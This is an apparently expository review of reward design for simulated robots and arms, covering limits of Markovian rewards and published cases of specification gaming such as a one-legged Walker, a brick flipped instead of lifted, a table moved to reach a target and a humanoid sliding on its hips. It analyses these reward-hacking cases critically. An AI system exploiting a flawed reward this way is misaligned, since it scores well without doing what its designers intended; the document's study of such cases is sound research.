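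This demonstration leaves open whether some Markovian reward could work. Hopper's documentation lists no upper or lower limit for the torso angle, so the angle could add up full turns over the whole episode. However, the observations don't include the angle at which the current jump began. The Markovian model may therefore have failed partly because the task was hard to learn, not because it was impossible to express.

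#### What Abel and colleagues prove

Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markovian reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, X and Y. The task is to choose each action in exactly one state, so the acceptable policies are X in the first state and Y in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, which makes choosing X in both states or Y in both states optimal too. No Markovian reward can therefore make the two acceptable policies optimal without also making the two unacceptable ones optimal.

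They give a similar example in which a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must keep moving in the direction it chooses. The difficulty is that the right action in one place depends on the action chosen in another.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues varied the settings of very small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It requires a finite environment and a task specified as policies or trajectories, so it does not apply directly to a walking robot with continuous joint angles.

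The proofs show that some tasks are inexpressible, but they don't show that walking without falling is one of them. The proofs also depend on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues consider only rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own states. If the state included the grid robot's memory of its first direction, a reward for keeping to that direction would be Markovian.

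### Adding memory to the state

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) shows how to add the necessary memory automatically. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The designer writes each reward as a logical condition on the past. The algorithm works backwards from that condition to find what the robot must remember, and attaches that information to each state as a label.

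They prove that the enlarged problem has Markovian rewards and is equivalent to the original, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) says that adding information to the state in this way is always possible "except for pathological cases".

The amount of memory needed depends on the condition. Recording whether a robot has ever fallen takes a single yes-or-no value. If a robot earns a reward when its right foot is on the ground now and its left foot was on the ground two steps ago, the four possible combinations of foot contacts must be expanded to 12 states. A condition on what happened exactly n steps ago can require up to 2ⁿ labels for each original state, which is over a billion for n = 30.

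A gait needs much less memory if the designer chooses what to record. DeFazio and Zhang add one value to the 35 measurements in their robot's state to record which diagonal pair of feet was last in the air. The robot earns a large bonus when it lifts the other pair while moving forward, and the value then switches. The robot has to lift the first pair again to get the next bonus.

They tested this method on three gaits, with five training runs of five million steps for each. It learned faster than the same algorithm without the extra memory and a version that received the last three states. Three states cover only about an eighth of a second, which may be too short to show which feet the robot lifted before. A version that received the current foot contacts did about as well on pacing but worse on the other two gaits.

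Another option is to calculate the reward from a stretch of recent movement. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot, using a moving window of 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, which is roughly one full cycle of a slow walk. One of the conditions is that the torso must always stay above a minimum height. In the logic used, a condition that must always hold gets the score of its worst moment in the window, so one bad step can lower the reward for many steps afterwards, whereas a plain sum would let good steps make up for it. The training reward uses a smoothed version of this rule.

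Atasever and colleagues report that their robot matched the intended gaits much more consistently than one trained on a hand-designed reward. The memory may not explain the whole improvement, because they also used recordings of expert movement to set the thresholds for their conditions. The policy also receives only the last 15 steps of measurements, so its input omits part of the history that determines its reward.

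#### What memory does not solve

Basing the reward on earlier steps as well as the current one can help capture some preferences about risk. Suppose one gait always returns 5, while a faster one returns 11 half the time and 0 the rest of the time, when the robot falls at once. The faster gait has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the steady one. Economists model this caution by giving each additional unit of return less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce the standard versions of this model when the discount factor is at least 0.5.

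Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the robot has already collected. Adding that running total to the state removes this obstacle in principle. The proof still holds because it covers every conceivable sequence of states, including those where the recorded total doesn't match the rewards.

The safety threshold for policies P, Q and R is harder to deal with because it depends on an average over many episodes, which a robot's memory of the current episode does not contain. Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums therefore also applies to a robot with memory.

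They also consider rules about what a robot could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. A similar rule for an Ant would be never to enter a posture from which it cannot get up. An ordinary reward can express this rule for any one simulated robot, but no single reward can express it for every possible set of physical conditions. The designer would first have to work out which postures the Ant can recover from, and the answer could change with stronger motors or a more slippery floor.

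## What did walking and running robots learn when they were trained on such rewards?

In several published cases, simulated robots learned to walk on one leg, run on their backs or slide along on their hips. Such a case is stronger evidence of a flaw in the reward if the odd behaviour scored at least as well as the behaviour the designer wanted. A reward can also give a flipped robot a higher score than an upright one without any robot learning to flip, because the robots may never try flipping during training.

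### True and local optima

A policy is a true optimum of a reward if no other policy has a higher average return. It is a local optimum if small changes don't raise its return but a very different policy would do better. Most learning algorithms change a policy a little at a time, so they can get stuck at a local optimum.

If running upside down is a true optimum, a better learning algorithm will only make the robot better at it, so the designer has to change the reward. If it is only a local optimum, some other behaviour would earn more reward, and a better algorithm or a luckier start might find it.

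In the blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) similarly distinguishes "reward hacking", where a solution earns more reward than the one the designer intended, from learning that gets stuck at a poor local optimum. He considers reward hacking the exception and poor local optima much more common.

To tell whether an odd behaviour is only a local optimum, one needs its return and the best known return on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), a study of how reliably researchers can reproduce reinforcement learning results, gives both for Swimmer, a jointed robot in a water-like fluid. A Swimmer that curls up and flails gets a return of about 130, while TRPO, a standard algorithm, averaged 214, so curling up is only a local optimum. The learning curve of a curled-up Swimmer can still look like success,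 and researchers had to watch video replays to see that the robot wasn't swimming properly.

Henderson and colleagues describe a similar trap for Hopper, which can earn about 1000 points just by staying upright. They report that another algorithm, DDPG, learned only to do this, while TRPO averaged 2965. But DDPG averaged 1632, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 607 to 2370, so some of its runs must have done more than stand still.

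Penalties for bad behaviour can trap a robot in a poor policy. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* notes that its locomotion tasks penalise falling and excessive effort. Early in training, when a robot cannot yet get far without falling, staying at the starting point or slowly diving forward can therefore look like the best available policy.

### The Walker that used one leg

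*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which presents a method for training robots from human comparisons, provides the strongest case against a standard reward. It reports that the two-legged Walker from the DeepMind Control suite, trained on the suite's own hand-engineered reward, learned to walk on only one leg yet achieved "the maximum scores". Episodes in the suite run to a time limit even if the Walker falls. Gymnasium's Walker2d is a separate task with a different reward.

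Walker2d's reward keeps rising with speed, so a one-legged gait can be a true optimum only if no two-legged gait gets a higher reward. If "maximum" refers to a ceiling on the reward, every gait that reaches it is equally good, and the one-legged gait was a true optimum, probably tied with ordinary walking. The reward then did not favor two legs, and chance could decide which gait the robot learned.

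Lee and colleagues show the gait in five video frames. They do not give the score or say how many training runs produced this gait, although they repeated each of their main experiments ten times. One-legged walking may therefore have been common or have occurred in only one run.

They then trained a Walker on 200 human comparisons instead of the suite's reward, and it learned to walk on both legs in what they call a more natural, human-like way. The researchers judged the clips themselves. Each comparison used two one-second clips, so all 200 required less than seven minutes of footage, and no experiment took more than an hour of human time.

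Lee and colleagues say that this result "clearly shows" how human feedback avoids reward exploitation. The result is promising, but it compares one pictured robot with another. Their training may also have differed in more than the reward, because PEBBLE starts with 10,000 steps of exploration without any task reward. Several runs of each kind would show whether the human comparisons or luck made the difference. It would also help to know whether the two-legged Walker's better gait lowered its score on the suite's reward.

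### Falls that beat walking and jumping

In some experiments, simulated creatures got their score by falling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring designs. In one anecdote, from the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures built from blocks, changing both their bodies and the networks that controlled them. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

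Sims's creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, rather than developing the clever limbs or snake-like motion he had hoped for. Some added a somersault to travel further. A simplified calculation shows why height raised the score. When a rigid pole topples around its foot, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, its average speed is one twentieth of its height per second, so doubling the height doubles the score. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

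In a later experiment, Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were motionless towers that scored well on height alone. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground.

Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This fall scored higher than the behaviour the researcher wanted, so better optimisation would not have removed it.

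Both cases are on video, but they are weaker evidence about Hopper or Walker2d than about movement-based scores in general. The creatures could evolve taller bodies and so fall farther, whereas a standard robot's body is fixed, which limits the distance it can gain by falling. Sims's ten-second trials also left little time for steady walking to cover more distance than a single fall.

### The HalfCheetah on its back

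Irpan's post includes a video of a HalfCheetah that learned to move on its back. It was trained with the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm, and Irpan describes the reward simply as the robot's velocity. As usual in this task, flipping over did not end the episode.

Irpan offers a guess at how the robot came to do this:

1. While it was moving at random, falling forward earned more than standing still, so it learned to fall forward consistently.
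2. After a fall, one strong push produced a backflip that earned slightly more, so the backflip became a habit too.
3. From then on, learning to push itself along on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

He presents the robot as an example of a local optimum, not of reward hacking. He does not give its return or say how many other runs ended the same way, so the video alone is not enough to determine which it is.

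*GEP-PG* (2018), a study of how learning algorithms explore, also supports his reading. It reports that a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, which causes a sudden drop in performance close to the optimum. This suggests that the highest-scoring policies run upright.

A policy that has learned to move on its back may also find it very hard to learn to run upright. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* calls flipping upside down an irreversible state for HalfCheetah. If the robot cannot get back up, exploring on its back will not lead to upright running. The policy would have to stop doing the backflip at the start of an episode, and its first attempts at running would probably receive less reward than its well-practised movement on its back.

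Henderson and colleagues found that chance had a large effect on learning in this task. They trained HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they appeared to come from different distributions in a statistical test. Across four algorithms, average returns on the same reward ranged from about 1250 to about 5040.

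The higher figure corresponds to an average speed of at least 5 metres per second. Moving on its back would be optimal for Irpan's robot only if it could earn at least as much that way, which seems unlikely. However, a return does not measure a robot's posture, so these figures cannot show how many runs ended upside down.

The video is therefore weaker evidence against the reward than the one-legged Walker. It does not show that the reward favours flipping over running.

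### Searches for varied gaits

Two other well-known cases come from experiments with quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a collection of different behaviours rather than only the fastest gait. These algorithms divide possible behaviours into cells and keep the best policy found for each. For walking robots, the cells usually represent the proportion of time each foot touches the ground, so one cell is for moving without any foot touching the ground.

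#### The upside-down hexapod

Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts, they first used a simulator to build a large repertoire of gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, grouped gaits by how long each of the six feet touched the ground and looked for the fastest gait in each group.

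The algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with all six feet in the air. The team had assumed that the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground. The score ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip did not count.

The behaviour was recorded on video, so there is little doubt that it happened. The elbow gait only had to be faster than other gaits with no foot contact. It was not compared with walking on the feet, so the case does not show that an upside-down robot scores higher on a reward for speed. The collection lists the case among unexpected but valid solutions, separately from goals that researchers had specified badly. Such a gait might be useful for a robot with damaged feet.

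The search measured only speed and foot contact, not which way up the robot was, so flipping over was a legitimate way to meet the request. The team had taken for granted that the robot would stay upright.

#### The hip-sliding humanoid

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach on a simulated humanoid in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. The standard objective for this robot combines forward progress, stability and low energy use. Their published results include a fast jumping gait, far from ordinary walking, in which the left foot touches the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

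The standard task also ends the episode if the torso leaves an acceptable range of heights. The team removed this limit, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of anecdotes, quotes their description of the result: the robot "immediately falls over and learns to use its hips to propel itself forward". It kept its torso and hands in the air and seemed to glide, with each foot touching the ground close to 0 per cent of the time.

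The team's algorithm can explicitly reward a robot for keeping its feet up. In one stage of each round, it trains a policy on a combined reward:

combined reward = c₀ × standard reward + c₁ × left-foot contact + c₂ × right-foot contact

Each contact term is 1 when the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adjusts the three coefficients to steer the search towards the gaits that would most improve the collection. If c₁ and c₂ are negative, the robot gets more reward by keeping both feet off the ground. Sliding on the hips could then be a true optimum of the combined reward and still score lower than walking under the standard reward.

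Dharna and colleagues describe the algorithm as rewarding new behaviour instead of success at the task, while Batra and colleagues describe their algorithm as a search for the best-performing policy in every cell. Under either description, the robot was not trained only to move fast.

The account is first-hand, but it gives no speed, score or number of runs, and it doesn't make clear what "immediately" means. If robots throughout the search began sliding as soon as the height limit was removed, the standard reward probably contributed. If the sliding robot filled only the cell for zero contact, it was the kind of result the search was designed to produce. Training a humanoid on the standard reward alone, with no height limit, and comparing its return with that of an upright walker would help separate these explanations.

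Dharna and colleagues class this case as an exploit of the simulated environment and say that the robot exploited bugs in the physics engine, but their account does not identify a bug. The team had removed a rule that stopped fallen robots from continuing, and the robot learned to move while fallen.

They also argue that the humanoid and the hexapod together show that such exploits are "the rule and not the exception". The resemblance supports this less than it seems to, because both searches defined their cells by foot contact and so included a cell for gaits with no foot contact. Similar solutions to that unusual requirement don't show how often robots trained only for speed would find such exploits.

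### The robot that rocked or hopped

In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (Sripada and Warrier, 2025), the balance between two reward terms changed what the robot learned. The robot is modeled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. It is about 25 cm tall and has four side-by-side legs that swing at the hip and can lengthen or shorten.

One robot was trained in simulation with a reward for progress in a chosen direction and a bonus for staying upright. The reward also penalised energy use, large actions and pushing joints beyond their limits. The robot learned to step with its outer legs while the inner ones mostly hovered for balance. When the chosen direction differed from the way it initially faced, it developed a lopsided gait, keeping one side mostly upright while the other swung back and forth.

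Sripada and Warrier also wanted the robot to roll like a wheel, so they added a reward for how fast it rotated (its angular velocity). When the reward for direction dominated, the robot hopped like a frog and twisted towards the goal. When the reward for rotation dominated, it rocked in place. They report that adjusting the reward alone never produced proper rolling. The robot learned to roll only after they locked its outer hips at 90 degrees, which arranged its legs like the spokes of a wheel.

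Rocking may have been a local optimum. A robot with unlocked hips could have rolled by holding them at 90 degrees, and rolling earns reward for both turning and progress. Sripada and Warrier do not report the returns, so it is unclear whether rolling scored higher.

The answer also depends on whether the added term counted backward turning as negative, and the paper gives no formula for it. If backward turning was negative, each backward rock would cancel the forward one before it, so rocking would earn almost nothing from the term and steady rolling would easily earn more. If only the speed of turning counted, fast rocking could compete. The learned rolling gait reached about 0.51 metres per second, which for spokes 12.4 cm long means turning at roughly 4 radians per second. A robot that rocked faster than that on average would earn more from the term than one that rolled, and with a large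 enough weight on the term, rocking could be the true optimum.

The evidence consists of still images and short descriptions of simulated robots, with no count of how often each behaviour appeared. Sripada and Warrier also do not describe a termination condition, so it is unclear whether one influenced the result. They present the frog hop both as the result of a failed attempt to produce rolling and as a novel gait that their analytical models had not predicted. The hop was a failure if the designer wanted a wheel-like roll, but it could be a good solution if the robot only had to reach its goal.

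## Do reaching and grasping rewards have the same gap?

Rewards for simulated arms also miss some failures, as walking rewards do. A fixed arm cannot fall over, but it can knock over a glass, tip a brick instead of lifting it, or hover beside an object for a whole episode. These failures are easier to detect than an odd gait because most arm tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a cube is off the table.

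### What a distance reward leaves out

The simplest reaching reward, minus the distance to the target, has no term for:

- collisions with the table, other objects or the arm itself
- the path the gripper takes
- the gripper's speed on arrival
- what happens to the objects in the scene

The reward can even favour a path through an obstacle. Suppose a gripper starts 30 cm from its target and moves 1 cm closer at each step. Its distance penalties, measured in metres, add up to about 4.4. If a glass of water stands in the way, and going around it keeps the gripper 15 cm from the target for ten extra steps, the total penalty rises by 1.5. The reward has no penalty for knocking the glass over, so an arm that does this gets a higher return than one that goes around.

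In open space, a gripper that arrives too fast overshoots the target and loses reward as its distance from the target grows again. A hard surface just behind the target prevents this by stopping the gripper. An arm that slams into a button can therefore earn more reward than one that slows down to press it gently.

These omissions are harmless in an empty scene. Gymnasium's Reacher moves in a plane with nothing to hit, and its target is only a marker, so the fingertip's distance from the target describes the task almost completely. Training can still fail, as in Irpan's example of a Reacher that never learned to stop spinning at high speed because its initial network weights produced near-maximum commands. But spinning keeps the fingertip away from the target most of the time, so it already earns less reward than reaching.

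A reaching reward's omissions matter once the arm can move objects. Irpan repeats a friend's story about a simulated arm learning to reach a target point above a table. The simulation defined the target relative to the table, and nothing held the table down. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target landed next to the end of the arm. Irpan warns that he has only heard the story and has not seen a video of it.

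### A staged reward for lifting a cube

A reward for closeness to a cube gives the arm no reason to close its gripper, so engineers usually add payments for later stages. The documentation of robosuite, a library of simulated tasks for robot arms, gives the dense reward for its Lift task as

reward = reaching (0 to 1) + grasping (0 or 0.25) + lifting (0 or 1)

The maximum reward is 2.25 per step. By default, the environment divides the reward by 2.25, but the figures below omit this scaling because it does not change any ranking. The formula does not use the motor commands, so it does not directly penalize violent movements.

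Episodes last 1000 steps by default, at 20 steps per second. The table is for a 500-step episode (25 seconds), assuming the gripper reaches the cube almost at once and stays close enough to earn nearly 1 for reaching.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers beside the cube throughout | 500 × 1 | 500 |
| Hovers, then lifts the cube at step 300 and holds it | 300 × 1 + 200 × 2.25 | 750 |
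| Lifts at step 300, drops the cube at step 400, hovers again | 300 × 1 + 100 × 2.25 + 100 × 1 | 625 |

The reward ranks all three correctly. It has no term for damage, but an arm that drops the cube still loses 1.25 per step until it lifts the cube again. Hovering is not a true optimum, because lifting earns more, but the hovering arm gets two thirds of the return of the arm that lifts at step 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, the late lift raises the return by only about 5 per cent.

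Hovering can also earn more on average than trying to grasp, if the arm is still clumsy. Suppose the arm tries to grasp the cube at step 300. If it succeeds, it earns 2.25 for each of the remaining 200 steps, or 450. If it fails, it knocks the cube out of reach and earns nothing more. Hovering would earn 200 over the same steps, so trying gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above 200/450, or about 44 per cent. Most failed grasps lose less reward than this, because the gripper can follow the cube. Early in training, however, the chance of success may be close to zero, and then hovering is better even if a failed grasp loses only a little reward.

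A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, describes a possible example. The user had swapped a different robot into a lifting task, and it "could only go close but not pick up". The task's original arm had learned to lift, so it was possible to learn lifting with the task's reward. The user had also changed the object's random position and removed one reward term, so any of the three changes could be the cause.

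Lifting terms have a further weakness if they measure the height of a single point. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another robot simulator, uses these two terms, with distances in metres:

reaching = 1 − tanh(10 × distance from gripper to cube)

lifting = max(0, rise of the cube's centre) / 0.02

The reaching term is 0.24 at a distance of 10 cm and 0.80 at 2 cm. The lifting term reaches 1 when the cube's centre has risen by 2 cm. The centre starts 2 cm above the table, so the cube is 4 cm tall, and tipping it onto one edge raises the centre by about 0.8 cm. An arm that held it there would earn about 0.4 per step from the lifting term while the cube was still touching the table.

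### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When the only reward was 1 for each step in which the bricks were stacked, the arm learned nothing.

They then added payments for intermediate stages:

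| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

When the arm was rewarded for grasping but not for reaching, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm learned to stack only when Popov and colleagues also added two terms that varied smoothly with distance. One rose to 0.125 as the fingers neared the first brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried that brick towards the second.

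While Popov and colleagues were designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it. They attribute this to calculating the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". According to Irpan, that point was on the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over puts this face on top, which raises the point by about the brick's height without any lifting.

Later accounts differ on how the reward used that height. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, say the arm earned reward for the height itself. The public list *Specification Gaming Examples* says the height had to pass a threshold. With a threshold, a flip that passes it earns as much as a proper lift, but if the reward kept rising with height, lifting the brick higher would earn more. The threshold account fits the published reward better, because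 that reward gives a fixed 0.25 once the brick is high enough.

According to the description of that published reward, a height of 3 cm is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Whether this is true depends on which point on the brick is measured. Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing a stacked brick more fully, with its top face above its bottom face and its bottom face aligned with the top of the other brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

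The flip was probably a local optimum of the whole reward. At 0.25 per step, an arm could earn at most 37.5 in an episode by flipping the brick, while Popov and colleagues report that policies with a mean return above 100 stacked the bricks reliably. This comparison assumes that the faulty version used the same reward values as the published one.

Popov and colleagues found two other failures while designing their reward. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical, because the reward depended on the brick's height but not on how the fingers held it. In the other, the arm kept holding the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If the interval between the two rewards lasted ten steps, an arm that stacked the brick would lose 2.5 in reward, then earn 0.75 more per step than by holding on, so it would recover the loss in four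 steps. But during training, the arm may lose the grasping reward without ever stacking the brick and earning the higher one.

The trained arms stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards by starting training episodes at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. From those starts, the arm learned within a million steps to stack the bricks, using only the sparse reward.

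### Paying only for success

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) propose a more general way to learn from sparse rewards. They trained a simulated seven-jointed arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck to slide it to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 for each step the object was away from its target and 0 otherwise.

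The simplest version of hindsight replay stores each episode twice, once with the original target and once with the target replaced by the place where the object ended up. The second copy counts as a success at reaching that place, so the arm gets examples of success even when it has missed every real target. The DDPG algorithm alone solved none of the three tasks from the sparse reward, but with hindsight replay it solved all three almost perfectly.

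Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with dense ones of the form

reward = λ × (distance before the action)ᵖ − (distance after the action)ᵖ

The distance is between the object and its target, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ at 0, the formula penalises the distance that remains. With λ at 1, it rewards the progress made during the step. The algorithm solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

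The set of rewards was less varied than it looks. If episodes are treated as endless, the returns for the same p are related by

return with λ = 1 is (starting distance)ᵖ + (1 − γ) × return with λ = 0

The policy cannot change the starting distance, so both versions rank all policies in the same order. They differ only in scale and in how easily an algorithm can learn from them.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure. First, the reward doesn't match the test of success. The dense rewards depend on the distance throughout the episode, while success depends only on whether the object is close enough at the end (within 7 cm for pushing and lifting, and 20 cm for sliding). Second, dense rewards penalize clumsy attempts, and in some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

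If a box is 20 cm from its target, the squared-distance reward is −0.04 per step. A clumsy push that leaves the box 30 cm away lowers the reward to −0.09, so an arm can get stuck leaving the box alone, just as a Hopper can get stuck standing still. The sparse reward is −1 in both positions, so a failed push doesn't lower it.

The result is evidence against simple distance rewards, but not against dense rewards in general. Popov and colleagues' staged reward worked on a task where the sparse reward had failed, and Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that successful dense rewards for difficult tasks are usually more complicated than theirs.

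Their sparse reward was also not enough on its own for the lifting task, so they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left these starts out, and hindsight replay alone always failed at the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could omit these starts if the target was sometimes on the table instead of always in the air.

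### The moved table

A reward for success can also miss unwanted behavior. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an arm that was learning to slide a block across a table, using hindsight replay, and brought the block to its target by moving the table. The list traces the case to an issue that Chopra reported in 2018 for FetchPush-v0, a pushing task in OpenAI's Gym library.

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the current version of the task counts the block as at its target when the two are less than 5 cm apart. If the early version used the same kind of test, carrying the block there by moving the table counted as success, just as pushing it across a fixed table did. Moving the table could then be a true optimum, as long as it was at least as quick as pushing the block. The list's entry is a single sentence with no video or success rate, so it shows that the shortcut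 was possible but not how often arms found it.

The obvious fix is to fasten the table down in the simulator without changing the reward. Designers can easily overlook such physical details. For example, the object the arm pushes in Gymnasium's Pusher task was less dense than air until version 5, according to the Farama Foundation's version history for the task.

The same list includes a simulated pancake-making robot that threw its pancake as high as it could to keep it off the ground longer. This was probably a local optimum, because a pancake thrown upwards at 10 metres per second lands after about two seconds, while one kept in the pan could stay off the ground for the whole episode.

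### Return and success as separate measurements

Many tasks for robot arms come with a test of success, so researchers can compare robots trained on different rewards. This has been useful for Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that Meta-World's developers rewrote many of the reward functions after users reported problems. The paper's results for standard algorithms differed from those in the original Meta-World paper, and it attributes the difference to the new rewards.

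*Meta-World+* (2025) warns that published results are not comparable if they come from different versions of the rewards, which follow different design philosophies and use different scales. It trains the same algorithm on ten tasks with each version and plots the success rates together. Success rates are comparable across the two versions if the test of success is the same, even though a return of 1000 can mean different things under each.

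Return and success can also diverge under a single reward. In robosuite's Lift task, an arm that always hovers beside the cube earns about 44 per cent of the maximum return and never succeeds. An arm that lifts the cube almost at once in 44 per cent of episodes, and earns nothing in the rest, has the same average return but a 44 per cent success rate. In robosuite's door-opening task, an arm can earn up to half of the maximum reward per step by reaching the handle and turning it without opening the door.

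Arm tasks usually already have a success test, which often needs only the final position of an object. The standard walking tasks have no equally simple test, so a designer who objects to a one-legged gait has to define an acceptable gait and measure it separately.

When a robot earns high return but rarely succeeds, the success test covers something that the reward leaves out. Comparing return with success can't reveal events that neither covers. The arm that moved the table passed the test, and an arm that knocked over a glass on the way to its target would also pass. Watching the robot can catch some of these cases, but human judges make mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated gripper that only appeared to grasp its object.

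## Does adding the missing terms by hand solve the problem?

An engineer who sees a simulated robot sliding along on its hips can usually write a rule against it, such as ending the episode, adding a bonus or penalty, or changing how the reward terms combine. These rules work well enough for real legged robots to walk outdoors. But each one covers only the events its designer thought of, and several create new ways to score well without doing the task properly.

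### Ending the episode at a fall

Ending an episode early takes away the robot's remaining reward, but this deters only the falls that the termination test detects. mujocolab, a library for training simulated robots, has separate tests for tilt and height. A height test alone can miss an overturned robot, as in Gymnasium's Ant task.

The library also distinguishes falls from time-outs. When a robot that walks well reaches the time limit, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned had it continued. After a fall, the algorithm should count future reward as zero. A designer who mistakenly labels falls as time-outs removes most of the deterrent against falling.

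Ending the episode when the robot falls also deters falling only if future rewards are positive. Suppose every term is a penalty and the reward averages −0.1 per step. Falling at step 10 then returns −1, while staying up for 1000 steps returns −100, so the robot does best by falling immediately. Adding a survival bonus of 1 per step raises the average to 0.9, so the early fall returns 9 and the full episode returns 900.

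A survival bonus doesn't change how policies rank if every episode has the same length and every step earns the bonus, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Adding a constant bonus to HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, would therefore have no effect unless the designer also defined a healthy posture.

A large bonus for staying up can make standing still too attractive. With the standard bonus of 1 per step, a Hopper moving at 2.8 metres per second earns about 3.8 per step, so it has to stay up for about 26 per cent of the episode to match one that stands still throughout. With a bonus of 10, it would have to stay up for 78 per cent. Hopping still earns more for a robot that has mastered it, but one that is still learning and often falls earns more by standing.

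Strict termination rules can also block useful movements. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to climb out of a pit too deep to step out of. The robot put its front feet over the edge and pushed itself up with its back knees. DeFazio and Zhang's rule, which ends the episode when anything but a foot touches the ground, would have stopped the robot from learning this.

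### The bonus for unhealthy robots

The bug that paid Gymnasium's survival bonus to unhealthy robots until version 5 could suggest that fallen robots collected it for hundreds of steps, but the old code shows a smaller error. Version 4 calculated the bonus as

bonus = healthy reward × (1 if the robot is healthy or the early-termination setting is on, otherwise 0)

With early termination on, which was the default, the robot received the bonus on every step, even if it was unhealthy. But the episode ended at the first unhealthy step, so the robot received at most one undeserved bonus per episode. With early termination off, the robot received the bonus only on healthy steps, so a fallen robot didn't receive it.

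One extra point makes little difference to a Hopper's return of 3800, but it makes more difference to the return of an untrained Hopper that falls after 20 steps. The Farama Foundation reports that the correction led to faster learning, possibly because the reward now drops on the step where the robot falls. Jiminy, another robot simulation library, follows the same rule as version 5, giving a survival reward of 1 on every step except the terminal one, which gets 0.

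Another error disabled a penalty. In the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that the simulator returned zero contact forces for Ant and Humanoid under MuJoCo 2.0. The reward's penalty for contact forces was therefore always zero. A designer who checked only the reward formula would have thought it penalized violent impacts.

### How large must a fall penalty be?

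A penalty for falling has to outweigh what the robot gains by moving recklessly. Take the two walkers from the earlier example, one earning 2 per step and the other earning 3 until it falls at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.98, their returns are about 100 and 130. By step 100, discounting has reduced the weight of a penalty to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133. The steady walker therefore has the higher return only if the penalty C satisfies

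100 > 130.1 − 0.133 × C

which means that C must exceed about 227, or 76 times the faster walker's reward per step. In general, if the steady walker earns a per step and the faster one earns b until it falls after T steps, the requirement is

C > (b − a) / ((1 − γ) × γᵀ) − b / (1 − γ)

If the faster walker stayed up until step 200, the penalty would have to exceed about 2700. A penalty that prevents early falls can therefore be far too small to prevent later ones.

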